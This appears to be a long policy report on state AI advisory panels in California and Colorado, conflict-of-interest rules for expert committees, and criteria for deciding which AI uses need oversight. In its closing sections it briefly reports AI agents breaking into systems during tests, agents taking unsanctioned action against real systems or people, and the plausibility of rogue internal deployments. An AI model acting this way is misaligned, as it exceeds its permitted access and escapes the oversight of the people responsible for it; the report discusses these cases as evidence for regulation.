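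On December 1, Newsom announced that he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could start the administrative work for laws the Legislature had not yet passed, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). He said that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills from the November recommendations. Two likely candidates mentioned in the article are Senator Jerry McNerney, who has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker, who has a bill on the pace of AI development. Becker had announced his bill on October 20, four weeks before the report came out, so the report cannot have been its original source.

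Newsom would have liked a special session, in which laws can take effect immediately. But a new Legislature was due to be sworn in on December 7, and the decision to call one would more likely fall to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra. Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Apart from this promise, the second panel's work has so far been taken up only in draft bills.

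### Colorado's two attempts to find a compromise

In 2024 Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205, and the state then looked for advice on how to make the law work. It covered AI systems that make or influence important decisions about people, in areas such as hiring, loans, school admissions, insurance and health care. Its sponsors wanted to prevent discrimination, and the law placed a duty of care on developers, who make such systems, and on deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use them. Many of the developers are ordinary software vendors, not frontier developers, though their products may run on a frontier model.

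Governor Jared Polis signed the law despite major misgivings. In June 2024 he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the law's main sponsor, wrote a letter convening a group to reconsider it. According to the Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group*, they asked the group to examine, among other things, a definition of AI closer to the federal one, more focus on developers and less on small businesses that use other people's software, and a shift from proactive disclosure to ordinary enforcement by the Attorney General. A scientific panel could have informed these decisions but not settled them, because they are choices about who bears which burden.

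The first group had 26 members, including lobbyists and four legislators, and spent the last half of 2024 on the problem. Its final report listed more disagreements than agreements. Rodriguez introduced a bill to fix the law, SB 25-318, on April 28, 2025, about ten days before the session ended. Technology companies and venture capitalists attacked it immediately, and it failed on the last day. In a six-day special session in August, legislators again failed to agree on the substance, but they moved the law's starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

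In a letter of October 13, 2025, Polis convened a second group, with 19 voting members and two nonvoting members. Only five of them had served on the first group. Unlike the first, the second group included no legislators or lobbyists, and a professional facilitator ran its discussions. Loren Furman, head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and one of the five returning members, had suggested a facilitator a year earlier.

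Organisations with a direct interest, including the Chamber and the Colorado Technology Association, took part in the group, so it was not an expert panel even though it had no lobbyists. Polis asked for "evidence-based policy solutions" and for solutions that would encourage innovation and economic growth. The members' main dispute was still over enforcement.

In March 2026, the voting members agreed unanimously on a framework. KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) describes its main parts. Developers would tell deployers what a system is for, what categories of data trained it, what its limits are and how to monitor it. Deployers would give consumers clear notice and explain in plain language what part AI played in a decision. The Attorney General's office would write rules on what a deployer must disclose to someone after an adverse outcome.

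The framework kept SB 24-205's focus on important decisions and its duties for both developers and deployers. It also kept advance disclosure, which the 2024 letter had suggested moving away from. The largest change was to liability. SB 24-205 had relied on a duty of care written specifically for AI. The group proposed dividing responsibility under existing anti-discrimination and consumer protection law, according to each party's role in what went wrong. For example, a court might ask whether a deployer had used the system as the developer advertised.

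This deal is fairly attractive to vendors. They hand over documentation, much of which careful customers would ask for anyway, and their responsibility for what customers do is more clearly limited. Consumers get notice and an explanation, but they may find it hard to prove discrimination under the older laws if they cannot see how the system reached its decision.

There were also some doubts despite the unanimous vote. The Colorado Technology Association tied its vote to "targeted revisions". Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, said that many members had attached caveats to their support and that a bill might not pass without significant changes. Her doubt was reasonable, since both attempts to rewrite the law in 2025 had failed. Rodriguez wanted to ensure that consumers could learn about a decision and correct mistakes. The legislature later passed a law on the subject,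 SB 26-189, in its 2026 session.

### Does study mean delay?

Critics often suspect that politicians use advisory groups to delay regulation. The dates only partly support Stein's version of this charge against California's first panel.

| Group | Convened | Reported | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, first panel | September 2024 | June 2025 | SB 53 became law about three and a half months later |
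| California, second panel | September 2026 | November 2026 | Draft bills, with none passed by early December |
| Colorado, first group | June 2024 | After six months of talks | A repair bill failed; legislators postponed the law by five months |
| Colorado, second group | October 2025 | March 2026 | SB 26-189 passed in the 2026 session |

California lost time. A state law signed in September normally takes effect the following January, so much of SB 1047 could have been in force in 2025, whereas SB 53 took effect in 2026. The delay on outside audits is longer. SB 1047 would have required them from January 2026, but at the end of 2026 California still did not require frontier developers to have them, and the state has until May 2027 just to publish its criteria for certifying verification organizations.

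It is hard to blame the panel for this. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, the panel recommended the kind of outside assessment that the bill would have required. Legislators took audits out of SB 53. They also didn't wait for the panel's final report before acting, as the Senate passed an early version of SB 53 almost three weeks before the report came out.

A subtler form of the charge is that the prospect of a panel made the veto easier, because Newsom could reject a bill and still appear to be doing something about AI. That may be true, but the dates cannot confirm it or rule it out.

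Expert groups are often said to help laws pass. California's panel probably did, but crediting it with the governor's whole change of position would be a guess. He vetoed one frontier AI bill and signed another a year later, after his own expert panel had reported. The second bill was also narrower, which might have been enough by itself. The politics had changed too, as the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 at the start of July 2025 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

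The evidence from Colorado supports both sides more strongly. A law the governor signed in 2024 had still not taken effect in March 2026. The legislature postponed it, but did so after the first group had failed to reach a compromise in half a year. Negotiating groups are especially prone to this problem, because a member who dislikes a law can gain by not agreeing. Furman said in October 2025 that she would support another postponement if the second group failed. Businesses that expected one had less to fear if the talks broke down.

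Colorado, however, offers better evidence that a group can help a bill pass. SB 25-318 reached the legislature without an agreement and died within days, while SB 26-189 followed a unanimous agreement and passed. Polis had changed the group's membership, removed the legislators and brought in a facilitator, and the old law's new start date was approaching, so it is impossible to say which of these mattered most. My guess is the date, because it gave companies a reason to settle before a law they disliked took effect.

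## Who should sit on the group, and how independent they must be

Governor Polis changed what kinds of people sat on Colorado's group before it reached agreement, and Governor Newsom picked California's experts by name. People who appoint an advisory body usually want four easily confused things from its members.

Expertise is knowledge of the subject, such as how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Independence is freedom from the influence of anyone who stands to gain or lose by the advice, including the official who appointed the group. Balance means that no single interest dominates. Representation means that the people AI will affect, such as patients or job applicants, have a say whether or not they know how it works.

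A group can have expertise, balance, representation or independence without having the others. A safety researcher at OpenAI has expertise but is not independent on what OpenAI should disclose. A committee with equal numbers of lobbyists for developers and for hospitals may be balanced but have no independent members. The Salesforce employee in the LGBTQ+ seat on Washington State's task force may have represented that community well, but also worked for a company that the group's advice could affect.

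Bommasani and colleagues state that the scholars who helped write California's 2025 report acted in an independent capacity and did not speak for their universities. That statement does not cover the writers' financial interests. Fei-Fei Li, one of the panel's leaders, was also running World Labs, an AI start-up.

### Tools for limiting conflicts of interest

A member has a conflict of interest when something they stand to gain or lose could affect their judgement, even if it never does. Governments handle these conflicts in several ways.

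| Tool | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Members list their jobs, shares, grants and other ties | Members may leave out ties that the form doesn't clearly ask about |
| Recusal | A member with a conflict stays out of the discussion and the vote | A developer's employee might have to sit out most of a frontier AI group's work |
| Waiver | The appointing body lets a member take part despite a conflict | The body that wants the member also decides whether the conflict matters |
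| Non-voting seat | An industry representative can speak but not vote | The representative can still influence the discussion |
| Fixed term | Members leave on a set date, and nobody can easily remove them sooner | Experienced members leave too |
| Limit on later employment | Members must wait before working for an affected company | Good candidates may refuse to serve |

The US federal government applies these tools differently depending on a member's role. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) explain in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* that many outside experts serve as "special government employees", who can work for the government for up to 130 days in a year and must use their own best judgement on its behalf. Other members are representatives, who speak for a particular group.

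The federal criminal law on conflicts of interest applies to special government employees, and it covers the interests of any company with which they are negotiating for a job. It does not apply to members who serve as representatives, because they are expected to take a side. States could copy this distinction. If a statute labels a developer's employee as a representative, legislators know how to read that person's advice.

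President Obama went further in 2010 and told agencies to stop appointing federally registered lobbyists to advisory committees. Several lobbyists sued, and in 2014 the White House budget office narrowed the ban to people appointed for their own judgement, so lobbyists could again serve as representatives.

### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, now a chapter of the United States Code (*Federal Advisory Committees*, 2023), is the closest the United States has to a general rulebook for advisory bodies. Stuessy and Marchsteiner counted 1,021 committees under it in fiscal year 2023.

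The Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced", both in its members' viewpoints and in relation to the committee's work. Its advice must come from its own judgement, without inappropriate influence from the appointing official or any special interest. Committees must announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep detailed minutes. The public can also read their working papers. The President or an agency head can close part of a meeting, but must do so in writing and for a reason that federal law allows.

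A federal official must attend each meeting of a federal advisory committee and can adjourn it. Most of these committees expire after two years unless someone renews them. When a committee that advises the President publishes recommendations, the President has a year to send Congress proposals for action or reasons for not acting. Few of the state AI groups could count on such a response.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not bind a commission that advises only Congress. Congress wrote the Act because committees advising the executive branch had multiplied and the public could not see how they influenced officials, so it defined an advisory committee as one that advises the President, federal agencies or federal officers.

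Whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act covers a group depends on whom it advises rather than who appoints its members. The Justice Department applied this test in *Applicability of the Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1982), an opinion on a commission studying the needs of Native Hawaiians. The President appointed every member and received a copy of the final report, but the commission made its recommendations only to Congress, so the Act did not apply. The department added that the Act would apply if the President or an agency began using the commission for advice.

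Congress sets the rules for its own commissions one at a time. It has created more than 170 since 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), and their structures and powers vary widely. A congressional committee can also hire advisers as temporary consultants, which is how the Senate Finance Committee created a commission in 1995 to study the consumer price index.

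The Act also exempts groups that advise state officials or agencies, so it did not cover the task forces in Washington, Mississippi or Colorado. States have their own laws on open meetings, but a legislature that wants a balanced membership has to require it in the statute.

The federal wording would be a poor model. Walters explains in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act* that courts generally either refuse to decide whether a committee is fairly balanced or defer heavily to the agency, because they see no legal standard in the text for measuring balance. A list of seats, like the one in Washington's statute, is easier to enforce because anyone can see whether a seat is empty.

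### Who sits on the FDA's committees

The best evidence on whether conflicts of interest matter comes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on questions such as whether to approve a particular drug. Members vote in public on specific questions, so researchers can compare their votes with their financial ties and with what the agency later did.

Most members of FDA advisory committees are physicians or biomedical researchers. The law also requires a consumer representative, and since 1991 the FDA has added a patient representative. Permanent members usually serve for several years, while temporary voting members join for a particular meeting (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*). Appointing temporary members lets the FDA bring in a specialist on a rare disease, but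 it also lets the agency choose some of the voters after it knows the question.

Industry has a non-voting representative on the FDA's drug committees. Industry organisations nominate this person, who is supposed to speak for the whole industry rather than one company. In April 2025 the agency announced that it would keep employees of the companies it regulates off its committees wherever the law allowed.

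The agency has been more flexible about voting members with ties to industry. As of 2006, it did not prohibit such ties and regularly issued waivers, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*. It could grant one if the member's interest was so small that it was unlikely to affect the integrity of their work, or if the agency's need for the member outweighed the potential conflict. An AI advisory group would probably rely on the second reason often, since it could say of almost any developer's employee that nobody else knew as much.

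### Do conflicts change votes?

In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast on individual questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favour, but members who also had ties to other companies showed no such bias.

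One explanation is that a consultant who also works for the company's competitors has little to gain from any one approval. These consultants may also be the experts everyone wants to hire. But companies tend to hire consultants who already think well of their products, so the payments may not have caused the favourable votes.

A pattern in individual votes does not always change a committee's decision. In an earlier study, from 2006, Peter Lurie and colleagues recalculated votes without the members who had conflicts of interest. The margins would often have been less favourable to the drug, but the majority would have been on the same side at every meeting. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes further research that found conflicts had little practical effect on outcomes.

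These findings are compatible because financial ties can influence a few committee members without changing the committee's answer, especially when most members have no ties. A small AI group would have less protection. Four people advised California in autumn 2026, so one member with a strong conflict of interest would have been a quarter of the group.

Consumer and patient representatives can have indirect ties to industry through the advocacy organisations they work with. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of them, a patient or consumer representative was actively involved with an advocacy organisation that had received money from a drug company that year. At 11 percent, the money came from the company whose product was under review.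 These are probably underestimates, because the researchers assumed that an organisation had no such donors if they could not find its donor list.

Members often did not mention these ties at the meetings. The FDA's disclosure form covers them under "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 percent of the form. The agency can let a member take part despite an appearance of bias. It does so at about a quarter of meetings but has never published these waivers. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected any votes.

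Many civil society groups that work on AI depend on a few large donors, and some donors have investments in AI companies. A legislature that reserves a seat for the public should therefore ask who funds the member's organisation, as well as who pays the member.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

The FDA does not have to follow its committees' advice, but it usually does. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings of the agency's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes that could be compared with a decision, 262, or 88 percent, matched what the FDA had done by November 2022.

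An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), found less agreement. The FDA departed from 22 percent of the recommendations from 376 voting meetings on medical products between 2008 and 2015. In three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than its advisers. Daval and colleagues instead found that the FDA was more likely to approve a drug after a negative vote than to refuse one after a positive vote.

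Much of the difference in direction probably comes from how long each study tracked the FDA's decisions. The earlier study stopped a year after each vote. At that point in Daval's data, the FDA had approved 85 percent of the new drugs that committees supported and held back 88 percent of those they opposed, so it was about equally likely to follow either kind of vote. By the end of Daval's study, it had approved 97 percent of the supported drugs but was holding back only 67 percent of the opposed ones. In some cases new evidence had arrived in the meantime, and the FDA rarely called the committee back to consider it.

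The FDA's agreement with its advisers does not prove that they influenced it. They may persuade the agency, or they may correctly predict what it was going to do anyway. Daval and colleagues also raise the possibility that the agency organises a committee to favour the answer it wants. The same doubt applies when a governor appoints a panel and then adopts its recommendations.

The FDA has also been consulting its committees less often, holding 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Its most criticised departure from their advice came in 2021, when it approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after a committee voted almost unanimously against it. Three committee members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later worked on Daval's study.

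### The menthol report and the Lorillard case

The FDA's tobacco committee shows that ties to a company's opponents can cause as much trouble as ties to the company. Congress created the Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee in 2009 and asked it to report on menthol cigarettes. The statute gave tobacco manufacturers and growers three nonvoting seats. It barred the nine voting members from taking money from the tobacco industry while they served or in the 18 months before they joined.

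Lorillard, which made the leading menthol brand, and R.J. Reynolds sued the FDA in February 2011. They argued that three of the committee's voting members had conflicts of interest because they had consulted for companies that sold products to help people stop smoking, and had been paid as expert witnesses in lawsuits against tobacco companies. The committee concluded in its report the next month that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health.

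In July 2014 federal judge Richard Leon ruled for the companies, ordering the FDA to reconstitute the committee and barring the agency from using the menthol report. An appeals court overturned that decision in January 2016, finding the companies' claimed injuries too remote and speculative to give them the right to sue. The court did not decide whether the three members had improper conflicts.

The FDA therefore won, but it could not use its own committee's report for eighteen months. It did not propose a ban on menthol cigarettes until 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. The lawsuit was only one of many reasons for the delay.

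The companies' complaint was partly reasonable, because someone who advises the maker of a nicotine patch could gain if fewer people smoke. But experts on the harm of smoking are likely to have testified about it or worked on treatments, and excluding everyone who had would have made the committee much less knowledgeable.

AI groups will have similar members. The head of an AI auditing firm could profit from a law that requires audits, and a researcher may have been a paid witness in a lawsuit against a developer. Disclosure rules should cover these interests too. Otherwise a developer that dislikes the group's advice could easily attack it by pointing to an undisclosed interest.

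### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act keeps independent experts and interested parties in separate bodies. Article 68 creates a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission selects members for their current scientific or technical expertise. They must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, declare their interests publicly, and take no instructions from anyone. A 2025 regulation allows up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms.

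Companies can instead join the advisory forum that Article 67 creates, alongside start-ups, academics and civil society groups. The Act requires the forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests.

Article 68 is stricter than the FDA's system in one respect, because it includes no waiver for a provider's employee whom the Commission badly needs. It also means no one has to be both a neutral expert and an industry representative. The panel can warn the AI Office about a model that may pose a systemic risk, so a member who worked for a provider might have to decide whether to report their own employer.

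The requirement is harder to apply to people who have recently left a company or will soon join one. Article 68 sets no waiting period for either group.

### When advisers join the companies

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53 illustrates this difficulty. Ziosi and the other contributors discuss which companies the law should cover and how detailed their safety plans should be, and frontier developers have an interest in both questions. Footnotes record that six of the 18 writers and advisers had changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, had gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, had gone to OpenAI.

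Two others had joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and one had joined an AI policy institute. The sixth, Michael Chen, had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the law's incident reports. Such moves can bring expertise into government as well as companies.

The footnotes are good practice, and many reports would have listed only the old jobs. According to them, Cuéllar and Ball completed their work while still at Carnegie and the Foundation for American Innovation. They do not include when either man began discussing a new job, so readers cannot tell whether those discussions overlapped with the writing. Nothing in the footnotes suggests that either man changed his advice to please a future employer.

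Ordinary disclosure works badly here because the conflict may arise only after a member fills in the form. A long ban on working for developers after serving would address this, but it would make members hard to recruit. Frontier developers employ many of the people who know this field, and few researchers would give up a year or two of possible jobs to sit on a temporary panel, often without pay.

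A lighter rule would be better for most working groups. Members would tell the chair as soon as they started talking to an affected company about a job, and would stop voting or drafting text on matters that affect that company. The final report would give the date the talks began. A longer ban on taking such jobs makes more sense for people who have seen several developers' confidential information, because a new employer could benefit from what they know.

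### Should developers' employees be members?

The case for keeping current employees of frontier developers off an expert panel depends on four premises:

1. The panel's advice could cost or save their employer a lot of money.
2. People in that position tend to favour their employer's view, even when they are trying to be fair.
3. A member can influence the advice in ways that legislators cannot easily see or correct.
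4. The panel can learn what these employees know without making them members.

The first premise is hard to dispute for a panel on frontier models, but weaker for a group that studies, say, the use of AI in schools.

Pham-Kanter's results partly support the second premise, since an employee's main financial tie is usually to one company. But those results concern votes on single products, and an employee may disagree with the company about safety. The direction of any bias can also be hard to guess, so legislators cannot correct for a developer's influence simply by assuming that it wants less regulation. Anthropic, for example, has asked for a stricter computing threshold, and a large company may welcome rules that are harder for smaller competitors to afford.

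On the third premise, one vote seldom decides the result, and the Google employee's vote did not decide it in Wisconsin. But members also choose the questions, suggest witnesses and draft text. According to Kanter and Mankowitz, the FDA considers a member's contribution to the discussion more important than the vote. Legislators who read only the final recommendation cannot tell which sentences came from a company.

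Most of the disagreement is over the fourth premise. Defenders of industry members reply that hardly anyone outside the companies has current knowledge. A professor may never have worked with a model at the scale the law covers, and a former employee's knowledge can go out of date within months. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a study of voting on FDA committees, starts from a similar concern that people with ties to industry may also have the most expertise. Excluding them could make a panel more independent but less accurate.

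This is a serious objection, but it exaggerates how much a panel gains by giving an employee a seat. Employees usually owe their company a duty of confidentiality, so they cannot share unpublished test results just because they have joined a panel. If the company gives permission, they can share those results as witnesses, without joining the panel. A member adds practical judgement, such as noticing that a proposed test would be easy to pass or that the panel has failed to ask about internal deployment. A witness who answers only the panel's questions may never mention these things.

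A non-voting seat would keep some of that benefit, but it would let one company's employee hear everything the panel says in private, including about competitors. Having companies review the panel's work from outside avoids this problem. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the second *International AI Safety Report*, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its contents.

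That arrangement would suit most expert panels on frontier AI. Developers' staff could testify and comment on drafts, but could not vote or write the text. The argument does not apply to a group negotiating developers' duties, because an agreement on those duties is worth little if no developer took part.

A company that reviews a panel's draft can win changes without the public knowing, as it could with California's first panel. A state panel could instead publish each developer's comments under the company's name, along with the panel's replies, leaving out only what it had agreed to keep confidential.

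## How to decide which uses of AI need oversight

No working group can examine every use of AI in a year or two, so once a group has its members, it has to choose what to study. There are four main ways to identify the deployment areas that need oversight.

| Draw the line by | Example | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | The EU's list of high-risk areas | Uses in fields where mistakes cost people most | Uses that belong to no listed sector, such as companion chatbots |
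| The decision's effect on a person | Colorado's "consequential decision" | A hiring tool in any industry | Harm without a decision about anyone, such as an agent breaking into a network |
| What the model can do | SB 53's computing threshold | Dangerous abilities before anyone misuses them | Simple systems in sensitive places |
| Where the system runs | Rules on internal use, or on government agencies | Systems that the public never sees | Differences in what is at stake within one location |

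A rule that covers a whole sector is the easiest to apply, because a regulator often knows the field already. But it can be too broad. A rule for health care, for example, would also cover software that schedules hospital cleaners' shifts. A rule based on the decisions AI contributes to would leave that software out, but someone would have to work out how much the AI contributed to each decision.

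A rule based on what an AI system can do can take effect earlier than one based on how people use it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, compared rules in places that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Prohibitions there address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. But a rule based on capability misses weak systems that people use badly. Flagging people on housing benefits for fraud doesn't require a frontier model, and the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) mentions algorithms that did this and led to needless investigations.

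Where a system runs matters partly because a legislature has the most control over its own state's agencies. Many of these agencies already use AI, or are considering it, in decisions on health care, housing and policing. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch urge states to ask first whether to use AI at all. Where a system runs matters even more for internal deployment, which tests based on sector or type of decision usually miss. A developer can also be wrong about where a system is running, as Anthropic was in its cybersecurity tests.

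### The European Union's list

The EU's AI Act combines sectors with specific uses. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside certification under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use in Annex III, which has eight areas:

- biometrics, such as facial recognition at a distance;
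- critical infrastructure;
- education and vocational training;
- employment, such as software that scans CVs;
- essential services and benefits, including life and health insurance;
- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- justice and democratic processes, including attempts to influence votes.

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it also matches a listed use. Tenant screening and car insurance, for example, are close to the listed essential services but not clearly among them. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, technical documentation and human oversight.

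Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act lets the Commission change the listed uses without a new statute. To be added, a system must be for use in one of the eight areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must at least equal that of the uses already listed. The Commission considers eleven criteria when judging the risk, including how widely people use the system, what harm it has done and whether those affected can avoid it. The Act doesn't assign weights to these criteria or set a minimum score for adding a use.

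The Commission can remove a use only if it shows that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block an addition or a removal within three months, and either can extend that period by three more.

The condition about areas is the harder limit. However dangerous a new use may be, the Commission cannot create a ninth area for it.

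### The first annual review

*Article 112* of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to check the listed uses every year. By August 2, 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether to extend the listed areas or add new ones. It must report on the Act as a whole by August 2, 2029.

The Commission completed its first annual review in May 2026 and did not change Annex III. It had consulted member states, received 547 responses from businesses, civil society and others, and sorted 3,791 incidents from a database run by the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30 percent deserved a closer look, and a third of those, or roughly 380, fell within Annex III's areas. Many of these matched a use already on the list, but others, notably political disinformation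 campaigns, did not clearly match any.

The European Commission acknowledges that this evidence was thin. The database draws mostly on media coverage, and its short summaries often gave officials too little detail to classify an incident. A hiring tool that rejects qualified people may never make the news. The Commission nevertheless cited a lack of incidents as one reason not to list AI tutors for people who study on their own. About a fifth of the respondents to its consultation wanted changes to Annex III, but the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list.

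The Commission marked companion chatbots, tenant screening, debt collection and therapy chatbots for further monitoring. A therapy chatbot that treats a particular condition probably counts as a medical device, and one that recognises emotions already falls under Annex III. Most of the rest match no listed use.

The review was also slow. Its incidents dated from January 2024 to May 2025, so the newest was about a year old when the Commission reported. A state group that copied the annual review would need more recent evidence to benefit much from it.

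### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, left unchanged the uses in Annex III, the criteria in Article 7 and the timetable in Article 112. It mainly postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for Annex I products by a year, to August 2, 2028. Until December 2027, the Commission will be reviewing the Annex III list while companies do not yet have to follow the rules for it.

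The Omnibus also narrowed the Annex I route. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The Omnibus's largest addition was a pair of bans, which took effect on December 2, 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission had pointed out this gap in its May report, when the Omnibus was already under negotiation. The bans depend partly on capability, so a provider can break the law without intending such images if its system foreseeably and repeatably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A test based only on intended use would not have covered a general image generator.

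### Colorado's two tests

The Colorado General Assembly focused oversight on AI used in decisions about people, both in *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) and in *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which followed an agreement by the state's negotiating group. The table compares the two bills.

| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems | Technology that processes personal data and computes an output for use in decisions about individuals |
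| Consequential decision | One with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether someone gets a service, or on its cost or terms | One about access, eligibility, selection or pay, or about price differences likely to limit access |
| Domains | Education, employment, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services | The same, minus legal services; housing means buying or renting a home |
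| Part the technology plays | "Substantial factor": it helps make the decision and could alter the outcome | "Materially influence": it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |

*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that SB 26-189 drops the "high-risk" label. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

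The last row of the table most affects what evidence a group would need. An outsider could often tell from a product's design that it *could* alter an outcome, but showing that it *did* may take records of real decisions, which the deployer holds. SB 26-189 reduces this problem by treating ranking, scoring and recommending as ways to affect an outcome. The Attorney General may also write rules with presumptions and examples.

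The new law is narrower in some respects, but it can now cover a scoring program that uses no AI. It has many exclusions, including advertising, search, content moderation, fraud prevention and medical devices that the FDA oversees. Health providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt from most of the new law except in employment decisions. A general chatbot is also excluded if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use.

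A company that builds a tool only for internal use is not a "developer" under SB 26-189, although it would still have a deployer's duties if it used the tool to screen its own job applicants. Neither Colorado law would apply to a frontier model that only does research, because the model makes no decisions about consumers.

### Three uses under the Article 7 criteria

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

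The table applies Article 7's criteria to this AI, to an agent with live internet access, and to a frontier model that does AI research within the company that developed it. A state group would replace EU law in the last row with state and federal law. Several entries are judgements that a group could reasonably dispute.

| Criterion | Acne prescriber | Agent on the live internet | Research model inside its developer |
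|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Intended purpose | One condition, few treatments | Almost any online task | Improving AI systems |
| (b) Extent of use | Small pilot | Wide | One company, possibly throughout its research |
| (c) Data | Health data | Whatever the user connects | Mostly code and experimental results |
| (d) Autonomy and human override | Physician approval at first, later a weekly sample | Can act before anyone looks | Depends on the developer's monitoring |
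| (e) Harm or serious concern so far | Too early to tell | Break-ins during tests | METR judged small rogue deployments plausible |
| (f) Possible extent of harm | One patient at a time, though an error could repeat | Many organisations at once | Very large but uncertain |
| (g) Whether people can avoid it | Yes, by seeing a doctor | Users can; the owners of attacked systems cannot | No |
| (h) Power imbalance and vulnerability | Patients know less than the company, and some may be minors | Bystanders may not know an agent is involved | The public does not know what is running |
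| (i) Reversibility | Side effects often pass | Nobody can recall leaked data | Flaws could pass to later models |
| (j) Benefits | Quicker treatment | Saved work | Faster research, including on safety |
| (k) Protection in existing law | Considerable, from medical and drug law | Computer crime law, mostly after the event | Little beyond SB 53 and similar laws |

The acne prescriber ranks last on these entries. The agent has the strongest record of incidents. Besides Anthropic's break-ins, Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The research model could matter more than either, but the case for that depends on harm nobody has yet seen. A group that gives most weight to criterion (e) would study the agent first, while one that gives most weight to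 (f) might start with the research model.

Two of the criteria work oddly for the acne prescriber. Under (i), the Commission may not treat any harm to health as easily reversible, so on a literal reading even a rash that clears up in a week is not easily reversible. Under (d), the physicians' checks count in the system's favour when the Commission decides whether to list a use. Once a use is listed, the checks make no difference to whether a particular system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. That seems sensible, because a company could otherwise escape the rules by paying a doctor to approve whatever the system prescribes. Relying on the checks could also mislead a group that assessed Utah's staged pilot at patient 50, when supervision is much closer than it will be for patient 5,000.

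None of the three could easily be added to the high-risk list under Article 7. Prescribing acne treatment and AI research are both outside the eight areas, though the prescribing software would probably count as a medical device and might be high-risk under Annex I. The agent could be high-risk because someone might use it for hiring or lending, but the main reason to worry about it is computer break-ins, which are not a listed use.

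Filling in the table properly would take different sources for each use.

| Use | What a group could find itself | What it would have to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Acne prescriber | The pilot's terms, and medical research on the treatments' side effects | From Nolla Health: how often physicians overruled the AI, and what complaints followed |
| Agent on the live internet | Product documents, system cards and published incident reports | From the developer: transcripts, near misses and attempts its safeguards blocked; from businesses: what access they gave the agent |
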